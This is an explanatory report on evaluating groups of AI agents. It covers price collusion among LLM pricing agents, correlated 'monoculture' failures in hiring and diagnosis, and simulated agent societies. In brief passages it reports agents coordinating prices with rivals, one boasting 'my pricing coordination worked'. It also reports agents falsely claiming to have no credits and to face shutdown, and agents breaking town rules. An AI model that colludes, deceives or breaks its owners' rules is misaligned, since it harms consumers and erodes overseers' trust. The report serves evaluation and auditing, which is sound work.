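| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 14 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 1 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0 | 16 |
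| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0 | 5 |

The GPT market had the highest prices, although the collusion index alone would rank it as the most competitive. Its mean index of −0.15 is not typical of any of its runs: prices fell below cost in two, profits were near the monopoly level in four, and prices drifted far above the monopoly price in fourteen. In four runs of the Gemini market, prices stayed at 3.00, which every Gemini agent had chosen in the first round. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each firm was earning less than half its Nash profit.

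Mixing models did not by itself lower prices. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee reports a similar finding from *Institutional AI* (2026), where pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

The outcome depended more on which models were competing. Gemini opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices during the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them, so a market with two Gemini firms tended to settle at a higher price. Two GPT firms were enough to keep most markets from settling. The seven individual effects of mixing models are less certain, because none passed Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, although the drop in the market with one of each model did pass a second test.

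Gemini led prices up but earned the least of the three models that settled. When it shared a market with DeepSeek, it charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. The six-cent gap gave each DeepSeek firm extra profit equal to 28% of the difference between Nash and monopoly profit. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The order of the top two is uncertain, since Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek when all four models competed. Still, an investigator looking for the firm that gained most could easily pick one that had only followed another firm's price increases.

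The theory of punishment also doesn't fit these markets well. After round 30, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. Prices stayed high because most firms had stopped looking for better ones, and a rival that kept looking could take their customers. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with minimal reasoning, so larger models might punish more or search for longer.

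### One model, several deployments

The model is only part of a pricing system. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, Technical University of Munich, 2026) kept the model fixed and changed how it received information and set prices. The control was close to the set-up of Fish and colleagues. Two Gemini 3 Flash agents each chose a price every round after seeing 100 rounds of raw data, including the rival's prices. The researchers changed one or more parts of this set-up and ran each version five times.

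| Version | Price index |
|---|---|
| Control | 0.97 |
| Agent picks from a list of 21 prices | 1.09 |
| Agent gives probabilities for the 21 prices | 1.07 |
| Probabilities, updated every 50 rounds | 1.04 |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 |
| History summarised | 0.53 |
| History summarised and rival's price hidden | 0.31 |
| All of these: summary, hidden price, probabilities, 50-round updates | 0.14 |

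Prices fell when each agent received a summary of the prices it had tried, with the average sales and profit for each, instead of a round-by-round history of the market. Shortening the raw history to five rounds left the index at 1.13, so too much data was not the only problem. Changing the output format alone made no difference, and neither did less frequent updates, although the score for the 50-round versions rests on only two decisions per run.

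The agents' notes suggest a reason. Agents given raw histories and visible rival prices discussed the rival in at least 96% of their notes, for example how it might respond to a price cut. Agents given summaries and hidden rival prices did so in at most 6%, and wrote mostly about which of their own prices had been profitable. Such notes may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but here their content changed along with the prices.

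The contrast also appeared in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents with raw histories left customers 15% of the available surplus, while agents that gave probabilities from summaries of their own results left them 95%. This was true with both 25-round and 50-round updates. The prompt does not explain the difference, because the 50-round version used the same profit-focused prompt as the raw-history agents.

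Hiding rivals' prices does not reliably stop agents from raising prices together. In one run of the harsher market, a raw-history agent faced an agent that saw only summaries of its own results. The raw-history agent kept returning to high prices, and the other, without seeing those prices, learned from its own sales that it could charge almost as much. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, with a cost of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.36.

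### Mistakes, fragile results and the word "collusion"

Some economists think many of these high prices are mistakes. A program that stops experimenting too early may never find out that undercutting a rival would raise its profit. Lee cites Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022), who showed that this can produce results that look like collusion. Bichler and colleagues found a clear case in UCB, a simple learning algorithm that favours prices with good or still uncertain results. UCB learned only from its own profit and had no rule for punishing a rival's price cut, yet two copies kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the ceiling.

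Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) reply in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that high prices harm customers whatever process produced them. That is true, but the process affects how long the harm will last. If the high price is a mistake, a seller with better software can profit by undercutting it. If rivals punish price cuts, better software will learn not to undercut. Bichler and colleagues saw the first case when they matched a raw-history agent with an algorithm that used the rival's prices to calculate what every possible price would have earned. The algorithm priced slightly below the agent and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds the agent abandoned its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

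Keppo and colleagues raise a different objection, that high prices depend on sellers being unrealistically alike. In their experiments, agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, had these effects on prices:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
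| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Lee's results seem to conflict with this because the two studies varied different things. Lee varied only the model and gave every firm the same goal and data. Keppo and colleagues found that differences in model size had little effect, while differences in goals, data or type of algorithm had much more. A market where shops buy from several vendors may therefore still have high prices if the vendors all give their agents the same task and price feed.

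Some of these differences do not carry over from one system to another. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without that instruction. The agents' plans mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future. The number of sellers is not a reliable guide either. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four raw-history agents all charged the maximum price. Laboratory results this sensitive can show that a given system is risky, but estimating how often prices rise in practice requires evidence from live markets, such as German petrol stations.

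Researchers still disagree about what to call these outcomes. Fish and colleagues follow Abada and others in defining algorithmic collusion broadly, as supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce "without human design to produce those outcomes". *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) uses a still broader definition that includes any undesired cooperation between AI agents. Many economists would also look for a pattern of reward and punishment. Lee notes that competition law generally requires an agreement. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

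The Gemini markets that stayed at 3.00 count as collusion only under the broad definition, because the firms lost money by it, no one had to punish anyone, and there was no agreement. A case closer to the legal idea comes from Vending-Bench, a simulated business run by the testing company Andon Labs, where agents could send messages. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Even here, it is unclear whether software can have the intent that a human conspirator has. That uncertainty may not protect the software's owners. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

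An evaluator can avoid most of this dispute by reporting separately how far prices are above the Nash level, whether rivals punish price cuts, and whether the agents exchanged messages or their owners arranged anything. A lawyer can then decide whether these facts amount to an agreement.

### What to vary and record

A sensible first test puts a single agent in a market without rivals, because a system that cannot price well alone may set high prices against rivals out of incompetence. Fish and colleagues ran this test on five models, and only GPT-4 reliably found the monopoly price. Asking the system about its intentions is no substitute for a test. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, told the same researchers that it would not help a seller collude.

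The evaluator can then run the full market until prices settle, force one firm to undercut for a single round, and return control to its software. Suppose the four firms have settled at 2.054 and the forced price is 1.60. If the rivals do nothing, the firm gains 0.154, and the rivals are keeping their prices high out of habit. If they drop to 1.331 for two rounds and then return to 2.054, the firm loses about 0.085 overall, as expected when rivals punish undercutting. If everyone stays at the lower price, the high price had lasted only because no firm had undercut it. Repeating the test with cuts of different sizes is useful because agents may ignore a small cut and punish a large one.

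The next step is to change the parts that mattered in the experiments:

- the models that rivals use, including mixtures and at least one conventional algorithm that searches well;
- the wording of the goal and the period over which the agent should maximise profit;
- the price history, both raw and summarised, with rivals' prices visible and hidden;
- the number of sellers, and whether they can send messages.

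Evaluators need to test these changes together as well as separately. In the Munich study, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history each roughly halved the price index, but together they cut it by about two thirds.

The evaluator should run each version many times and treat each run, rather than each round, as one observation. In Lee's markets, differences between runs accounted for 75% to 99% of the variation in the collusion index, so 20 runs of 200 rounds provide little more than 20 independent observations. Five runs can be too few, as when Bichler and colleagues hid the rival's price and the results ranged from about 0.25 (fairly competitive) to 0.93 (close to monopoly).

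For every run, the evaluator should publish the collusion index, the price index, consumer surplus, and the full path of prices and sales. The path matters because an average price of 0.26 could come from prices holding steady, as they would under an agreement, or from one seller repeatedly undercutting another, and these call for different responses. Bichler and colleagues also want companies to log the model version, the prompt, the data and notes the agent saw, the price it recommended and any human override. With those records, an investigator can rebuild the system as it was on the day prices rose and repeat the forced price cut.

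## Checking whether the same people are failed everywhere

When employers, lenders or clinics use AI to judge individuals, the loss can fall on a few people who get a wrong decision everywhere they go, rather than being spread over all customers as it is with high prices. A *systemic failure* occurs when every available system fails or rejects the same person. One possible cause is *monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, so their choices and errors are correlated. Monoculture can also make traders sell at the same moment or narrow the range of ideas in circulation, but the method described here concerns decisions about individuals.

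### Ten candidates and three employers

The method comes from *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), which begins with an example of three employers and ten excellent candidates. Each employer wrongly rejects two of the ten, an error rate of 20%.

| Candidates | If employers reject the same two | If employers reject different people |
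|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | All three reject them | Only employer 1 rejects them |
| 3 and 4 | Nobody rejects them | Only employer 2 rejects them |
| 5 and 6 | Nobody rejects them | Only employer 3 rejects them |
| 7 to 10 | Nobody rejects them | Nobody rejects them |
| Left jobless | 2 | 0 |

An audit of each employer would find the same 20% in both columns. The average doesn't show the difference because both columns contain six wrong rejections. But a third rejection leaves a candidate with no offers, which is much worse than one rejection for a candidate who has two other offers.

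### Building the failure matrix

To find systemic failures, an assessor needs every system's result for the same people:

1. Make a table with a row for each person and a column for each system. Enter 1 where the system fails the person and 0 where it does not. This is the *failure matrix*.
2. Count the rows that contain only 1s, and divide by the number of people. This is the systemic failure rate.
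3. Multiply the systems' error rates to get the rate expected if their errors were independent. For three systems with 20% error, this is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.
4. Repeat the count for the same people whenever an owner updates a system.

With 1,000 applicants, the assessor would expect about 8 systemic failures if the three systems' failures were independent. There could be as many as 200 if all three failed the same people.

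Toups and colleagues applied the method to commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using their results on eleven datasets from 2020 to 2022. The systems recognised emotions in faces, spoken commands, or positive and negative opinions in text. Systemic failures were more common than independence predicts in all eleven datasets. These are four of them, with the expected rate calculated from the three error rates:

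| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | Expected systemic failures | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| FER+ (faces) | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% |

The last row shows why an assessor should report the rates as well as their ratio. For AMNIST, the observed rate is roughly 200 times the expected rate, but only 2 recordings in 1,000 caused every system to fail. For DIGIT, the ratio is about 5, but one recording in eight caused every system to fail.

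Improving individual models did little for the cases that all three systems failed. When one system improved from one year to the next, on average only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both others had failed, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have corrected. On WAIMAI, Amazon's error rate fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, but its system corrected 78 systemic failures and created 78 new ones, so the total did not change. An assessor therefore has to rebuild the matrix after an update, though the failure rates of these old systems are a poor guide to those of current products.

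### Are some cases simply harder?

The independence baseline assumes that a system is equally likely to fail on every case. This is rarely true, because cases differ in difficulty. A blurred photograph, for example, is harder to classify than a sharp one. Suppose three systems each fail on 70% of hard cases and 3.3% of easy ones, and a quarter of cases are hard. Each system then fails on about 20% of cases overall. If their errors are independent within each group, all three fail on about 0.25 × 0.7³ ≈ 8.6% of cases, more than ten times the 0.8% expected under the baseline.

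Toups and colleagues found that a model of this kind could fit their data only if about a quarter of cases were around 3.5 times as hard as average, which they considered extreme. They kept the simpler baseline because difficulty depends on who is judging. A voice may be hard for three systems trained on similar recordings but easy for any human listener. They add that an applicant rejected by every employer is unemployed whatever the reason for the rejections.

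The choice of baseline can reverse a finding about monoculture. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to more than 14,000 questions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. After they allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the apparent correlation between models disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

But their baseline estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If all three employers reject candidates 1 and 2, this baseline rates those candidates as hard cases and leaves no agreement unexplained. The same thing happened when Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models. The models' shared errors seemed to come from difficult questions until the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend deciding in advance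 which kinds of agreement the baseline may explain, trying several baselines and including a varied set of models.

Disagreement between human labellers can also help indicate how difficult an example is, independently of the models. In FER+, ten people labelled each face. Systemic failures were more common on faces where they disagreed, but some occurred even on faces that nearly everyone labelled the same way, so difficulty seems to explain only part of the pattern.

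### Shared errors in language models

Buying from different vendors offers less protection than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 71 language models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random would match 33% of the time, although this baseline is too low if some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

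Two models can give the same wrong answer without a systemic failure, because a third may be right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures separately how often two models are both wrong and, when they are, how often they give the same answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, yet at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote among the fifteen was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

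The relevant figure depends on the decision. A job applicant needs only one employer to say yes, so the figure that matters would be the 1.6% of cases that every model gets wrong. A patient with conflicting diagnoses must work out which is right, and if most systems give the same wrong answer, their agreement will look like confirmation.

An assessor should count systemic failures directly instead of estimating them from the average correlation between pairs of models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), fifteen leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one test and 6 of 200 in another. Both rates, about 3%, were far above what a standard formula predicted from the pairwise correlations.

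### Evidence from hiring

The best evidence from real decisions covers 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All of these employers used models from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that 10% of people who applied for four positions got no recommendation for any of them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the decisions had been independent, only about 3% (0.418⁴) of these people would have got no recommendation. Only 522 people applied for ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, got no recommendation. For every number of applications, the observed rate was also higher than a more careful baseline that used the rejection rate of each position.

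Shared data probably contributed to the pattern. Although pymetrics trained models for particular jobs, it stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. One bad session could therefore count against someone at several employers. An assessor who checked only whether employers used the same model would miss this.

Applying more widely would have helped. Bommasani and colleagues ran 495 of the models on 939 applicants, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. When simulated applicants applied only to related positions, they needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the rejections were independent.

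The study counts rejections but doesn't measure how well applicants would have done the jobs, so the number of mistaken rejections is unknown. Its comparison with ordinary hiring is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on an earlier experiment in which researchers sent fictitious résumés, designed to be equally appealing, to 108 large US companies. Those rejections fit the independence baseline, but real applicants differ in quality, which would produce correlated rejections even if every employer judged them separately.

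Language models are now taking over some of this screening. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open-weight models to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for base models, which are trained only to predict text, and 17.3% after the further training that turns them into assistants.

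This increase is not necessarily harmful. One applicant in each pair has to lose, so ten perfect judges would exclude half of all applicants by this measure. The trained models also gave more weight to qualifications. But changing an applicant's graduation date changed the result, which is a clearer sign of harm. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for profiles that suggested an applicant over 40 and 14.5% for otherwise comparable younger profiles. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after the further training, so switching vendors would often not have helped.

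### Lending and diagnosis

Research on lending is more theoretical. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses loan applications to several banks as an example, and proposes judging a set of models by the probability that all of them fail the same person. Applying this measure to real lenders requires data that link each person's applications across banks. With such data, an assessor can count the people whom every bank rejects, but can't tell how many of them deserved credit, because none received a loan to repay. Estimating that number requires other evidence, such as a trial that approves some borderline applicants at random.

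In medicine, a later test can often show who was right. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven AI systems all failed the same 11 of 32 clinical cases. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. No system expressed uncertainty on a case it failed, so a patient would have had no warning. However, the benchmark consists of unusually difficult cases, so the 34% failure rate does not apply to ordinary patients.

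Systemic failures can also be more common in some groups than in others. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions, using biopsy results as the correct answers. Both models failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than expected from independent errors for the darkest skin tones, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. An assessor should therefore calculate the observed and expected rates separately for each group.

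### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

Monoculture can also hurt the firms that use the algorithm. Suppose two firms each hire one person, in random order, from a pool with one outstanding candidate. Each firm's recruiter spots that candidate 60% of the time, independently of the other. A vendor's algorithm does so 80% of the time, but gives both firms the same ranking.

| Method | Chance that a given firm hires the outstanding candidate | Chance that either firm does |
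|---|---|---|
| Both firms use recruiters | 42% each | 84% |
| One firm uses the algorithm | 56% for that firm, 36% for the other | 92% |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 40% each | 80% |

Two recruiters both miss the candidate 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, while the shared algorithm misses them 20% of the time. But each firm has a better chance of getting the candidate with the algorithm, whether the other firm uses a recruiter (56% against 42%) or the algorithm (40% against 36%). Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 40% chance instead of 42%, so both are worse off, as in the ten-system case.

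Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a general version of this result. They compare it to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. Their theorem applies when two conditions hold:

- *Preference for the first position.* When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice in that ranking.
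- *Preference for weaker competition.* The firm that hires second does better on average if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is an algorithm more accurate than the human recruiters that both firms will choose, even though they would hire better people on average without it. The proof covers two firms with one vacancy each. It assumes that recruiters are equally accurate and make independent errors, that a candidate is worth the same to either firm, and that candidates accept the first offer they get. Welfare means the total value of the people hired, so the theorem does not account for the harm of rejection to applicants.

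The welfare loss from sharing an algorithm may be small. In one example with three candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that sharing the algorithm lowered welfare by about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. They also describe a standard ranking model in which sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst-case loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare there.

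### When sharing a better model helps

A large enough gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of independence. If the algorithm in the two-firm example spots the outstanding candidate 90% of the time, sharing it gives each firm a 45% chance of hiring the candidate, compared with 42% when both use recruiters. The paradox occurs only when the algorithm's accuracy is between 75% and 84%. Even at 90%, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other a recruiter, which raises the chance that either firm hires the candidate to 96%.

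Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated a job market with real résumés and human ratings of the applicants. Firms hired the best people when each used one of the latest models, although those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random. Among the markets that used AI, the one with a single shared model was worst for firms. But applicants in that market got jobs they liked more on average, counting only those who found work, because the most popular applicants could choose between several offers.

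Sharing a model may not increase the number of people without jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if firms keep hiring until they fill their vacancies, a candidate rejected by the first firm can still be the best one left for the next. If the three employers in the earlier example have one vacancy each, seven of the ten candidates will miss out whichever models the employers use. Monoculture then changes who misses out, and the assessor should check whether the same kinds of people keep losing. Diagnosis is different, because missing one patient's illness does not give another patient a correct diagnosis.

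### Human decisions are correlated too

Replacing AI with people does not guarantee independent judgements. Two certified dermatologists examined the same 656 skin images as the AI models, and their results were even more homogeneous than the models', meaning that both were right or both were wrong more often than independence predicts. Unlike the models', the dermatologists' homogeneity did not vary significantly with skin tone. Two doctors and two models are too few to show how people and AI compare in general, and the result is reversed in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

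Many organisations rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes, which works only if the person and the model make different mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a model trained on medical texts may have learned the same misleading rules of thumb as doctors. Even if doctors and models both fixate on first impressions, they may do so for different patients, so a clinic has to test them on the same cases. If the doctor and the model each miss 10% of diagnoses, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Adding the doctor's unaided diagnoses as another column in the failure matrix shows where in that range the clinic falls.

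## Testing populations of AI agents before deployment

The failure matrix records each system's decision as if the other systems were not there. That works for screening or diagnosis, but not for agents that bargain with or copy one another, because each agent's behaviour then depends on which other agents are present. An evaluator can study such agents before release with a *population test*, which runs many of them together in simulation and measures the collective result. The road, server and pricing experiments were simple population tests.

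A population test is a kind of *agent-based model*, a simulation in which many individual decision-makers follow rules or run models and the modeller observes the collective result. In older agent-based models, the modeller wrote the rules, whereas language models acquire habits and values in training and then adapt to the agents they interact with. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that, as a result, neither the model nor the setting alone can explain what a group will do.

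### Seven choices

Suppose 400 firms plan to let AI agents negotiate their delivery contracts. Each contract must state whether the buyer or the seller insures the goods in transit. Either rule works if both sides expect it, so the market will probably settle on one of them. The evaluator wants to know which one, how many deals will fail before then, and who will end up paying. The test requires seven choices, and each has an easier option with a drawback.

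- *Environment.* The agents should have the same forms, tools and deadlines as in the real market. A game with two buttons is cheaper, but it rules out everything else an agent might do, such as walking away or raising the price to cover the insurance.
- *Objectives.* The instructions should be ones that real owners would write, including aggressive ones. A single neutral instruction leaves out the owners most likely to cause trouble.
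- *Mix of models.* The agents should run on different models in roughly the proportions expected in the market. Copies of one model are easier to run, but they cannot show how different models treat each other.
- *Group size.* The evaluator should try several sizes, up to the full 400 if possible. A test with a dozen agents can miss results that appear only in large groups.
- *Shared information.* Each agent should see only what its firm would know. Showing everyone the same complete record is simpler, but it removes disputes that arise because firms know different things.
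- *Repeated runs.* One long run cannot separate a typical result from an accident. If none of *n* independent runs ends badly, the true rate of bad endings could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. That is 45% after five runs, 9.5% after thirty and 1% after three hundred.
- *Collective measure.* Counting completed deals is easy, but the count would be the same if small firms paid for all the insurance. The evaluator needs separate results for each group of firms.

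Large groups and many runs quickly become expensive together, because every decision normally requires a call to a model.

### Ten thousand agents from 1,365 stored answers

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) presents a way to avoid this cost. It uses a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and the agents are not told to reach agreement across the whole group.

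Every meeting has four possible results, since each of the two agents can say either word. An agent with up to five meetings in memory can therefore be in only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states. The researchers prompted the model once with each state, recorded the probability it gave to each word, and then ran the simulation by drawing words from these stored probabilities. With 10,000 agents, a single round takes 20,000 choices, none of which requires running the model. Simulations with stored probabilities closely matched those in which the models answered directly.

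The study covered eleven word pairs and four models that are now several generations old: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. Each population contained copies of one model. In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified some of them, so that a word the agents slightly preferred won far more often than that preference would suggest.
- It created others, with neutral agents settling on one word much more often than the other.
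- It reversed some. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

The direction also depended on the model. The four models had nearly identical individual tendencies on "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his".

A simplified version of the game shows how the result can reverse. Suppose agents open with word A 60% of the time and repeat their word after a match. After a mismatch, an agent that said A switches with probability 0.8, and one that said B switches with probability 0.4. In a large population, the share saying A falls from 60% to 50%, 40% and then 31% in successive rounds, and B eventually wins. With two agents, A still wins 43% of the time because both may open with A and stay there. Testing one agent would therefore suggest that A is the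 favourite, and testing two would suggest a close contest, but a large group would almost always choose B.

Group size had a similar effect in the experiment. When GPT agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and nearly all with a thousand. Above some threshold size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was as low as two agents for Llama on "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ on "Black" and "White". Large Llama populations sometimes failed to agree on two of the word pairs.

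Flint and colleagues use "bias" to mean that a group favours one of two equally good options, and they caution that this does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values. They chose word pairs already known to be sensitive to bias, so the results do not show how often preferences reverse in ordinary tasks. For the 400 firms, the evaluator should raise the group size until the result stops changing. The stored-answer method would help only if the evaluator could reduce each agent's situation to a short list of states, which free negotiation does not allow. The effect of group size remained when agents could add short written reasons, but the researchers have not yet established whether preferences still reverse.

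### Strategies that an evaluator can read

Another way to test large groups is to ask a model for a whole strategy instead of one decision at a time. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models describe strategies in words and then turn them into code. Each model wrote 512 strategies with an "exploitative" attitude and 512 with a "collective" one, although two weaker models produced fewer that worked. The resulting programs then played in groups of 4 to 256 without further calls to the models.

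The agents played three games of twenty rounds each. In the *public goods game*, an agent gives up 1 point to create 2 points that the whole group shares. In the *collective risk game*, everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes. In the *common pool game*, agents harvest from a stock that regrows. If they all show restraint, the stock recovers fully every time and each agent earns 2 points a round, or 40 in all. If they all harvest intensively in the first round, each earns 4 points and nothing afterwards.

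In the public goods game, group size directly changes the incentive to contribute. An agent that contributes one point gets back 0.5 points in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

Because the strategies are code, an evaluator can read them before release and find out why a group fails. GPT-5 Mini did very badly in the collective risk game in groups of 16 or more. Some of its strategies assumed a schedule, such as even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds, and punished any player who did not follow it. The prompt had forbidden such schedules, and the other players had no information about them.

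Willis and colleagues also modelled how people might choose their agents. They gave each of 512 simulated users a random model and attitude. After each generation, the 64 most successful users kept their choices, while the rest copied other users, chosen with probability proportional to score, with a 10% chance of a random change. The table shows where the final generation's welfare lay between the worst and best possible levels, over 100 simulations of each kind.

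| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Most common winner in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 20% | 12% | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100 of 100) |
| Collective risk | 52% | 20% | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100 of 100) |
| Common pool | 73% | 5% | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (98 of 100) |

Collective strategies won only in the common pool game with groups of four. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of restrained agents, which then do so well that others copy them. This almost never happens in a group of 64.

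The abstract of the study's February 2026 version reports that newer models tend to produce worse collective results than older ones when agents put individual gain first. In the common pool game, Claude, Gemini and GPT scored close to the minimum unless most agents had collective instructions, while the older Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B did better. But Mistral wrote nearly the same strategies under both instructions, so it may have done less damage only because it could not follow the exploitative one. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model newer than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, did well in the public goods game even when every agent was exploitative. The study tested only six models, which also differ in developer, size and training, too few to separate the effect of age from those differences.

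The finding about user choice is more useful, but it assumes that users can see each other's results and switch freely. Few owners would type "be exploitative", so an evaluator could also repeat the test with instructions such as "get me the best deal you can" and check whether the strategies change.

### Five small societies

Fixed strategies leave out conversation, memory and changes over time. Emergence AI, a company that builds agent systems, included all three in a simulated town with more than 40 locations, 120 tools and a town hall where agents vote on rules. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each (*Emergence World*, 2026). In four copies, all the agents ran on one model, a different one in each copy, and the fifth copy mixed the four models. All the agents had the same written rules against theft, violence and arson.

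| Model | Survivors in its own world | Actions that broke the rules, own world | Same model in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Three of the ten agents in the mixed world survived. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it. The tenfold drop for Grok fits that conclusion, but the evidence is thin. Claude's increase comes from three violations in 8,168 actions. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed world committed 91% of the violations there, while the third broke the rules in only 0.6% of its actions, so agents on the same model differed as much as agents on different models. Akkil and colleagues also attribute Grok's better behaviour to a law-abiding majority around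 it, but elsewhere they describe the Claude agents as surrounded by a majority that broke the rules.

The choice of measure made a clearer difference. The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, which an evaluator who counted only crimes would have missed. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down, while the records showed that it still had some. Counting every statement that sounded dishonest would also have been misleading. In the mixed world, an AI classifier flagged 28 statements as deception, but a check against the records confirmed only 12, and some of the others were true reports of thefts.

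### A town where the money stopped

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) built a larger economy on the map of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. Its 100 agents work shifts, buy food and can own some of the 762 businesses. The researchers compared runs with few tourists and runs with twelve times as many. They call this a shock, but in the main comparison arrivals stay steady within each run.

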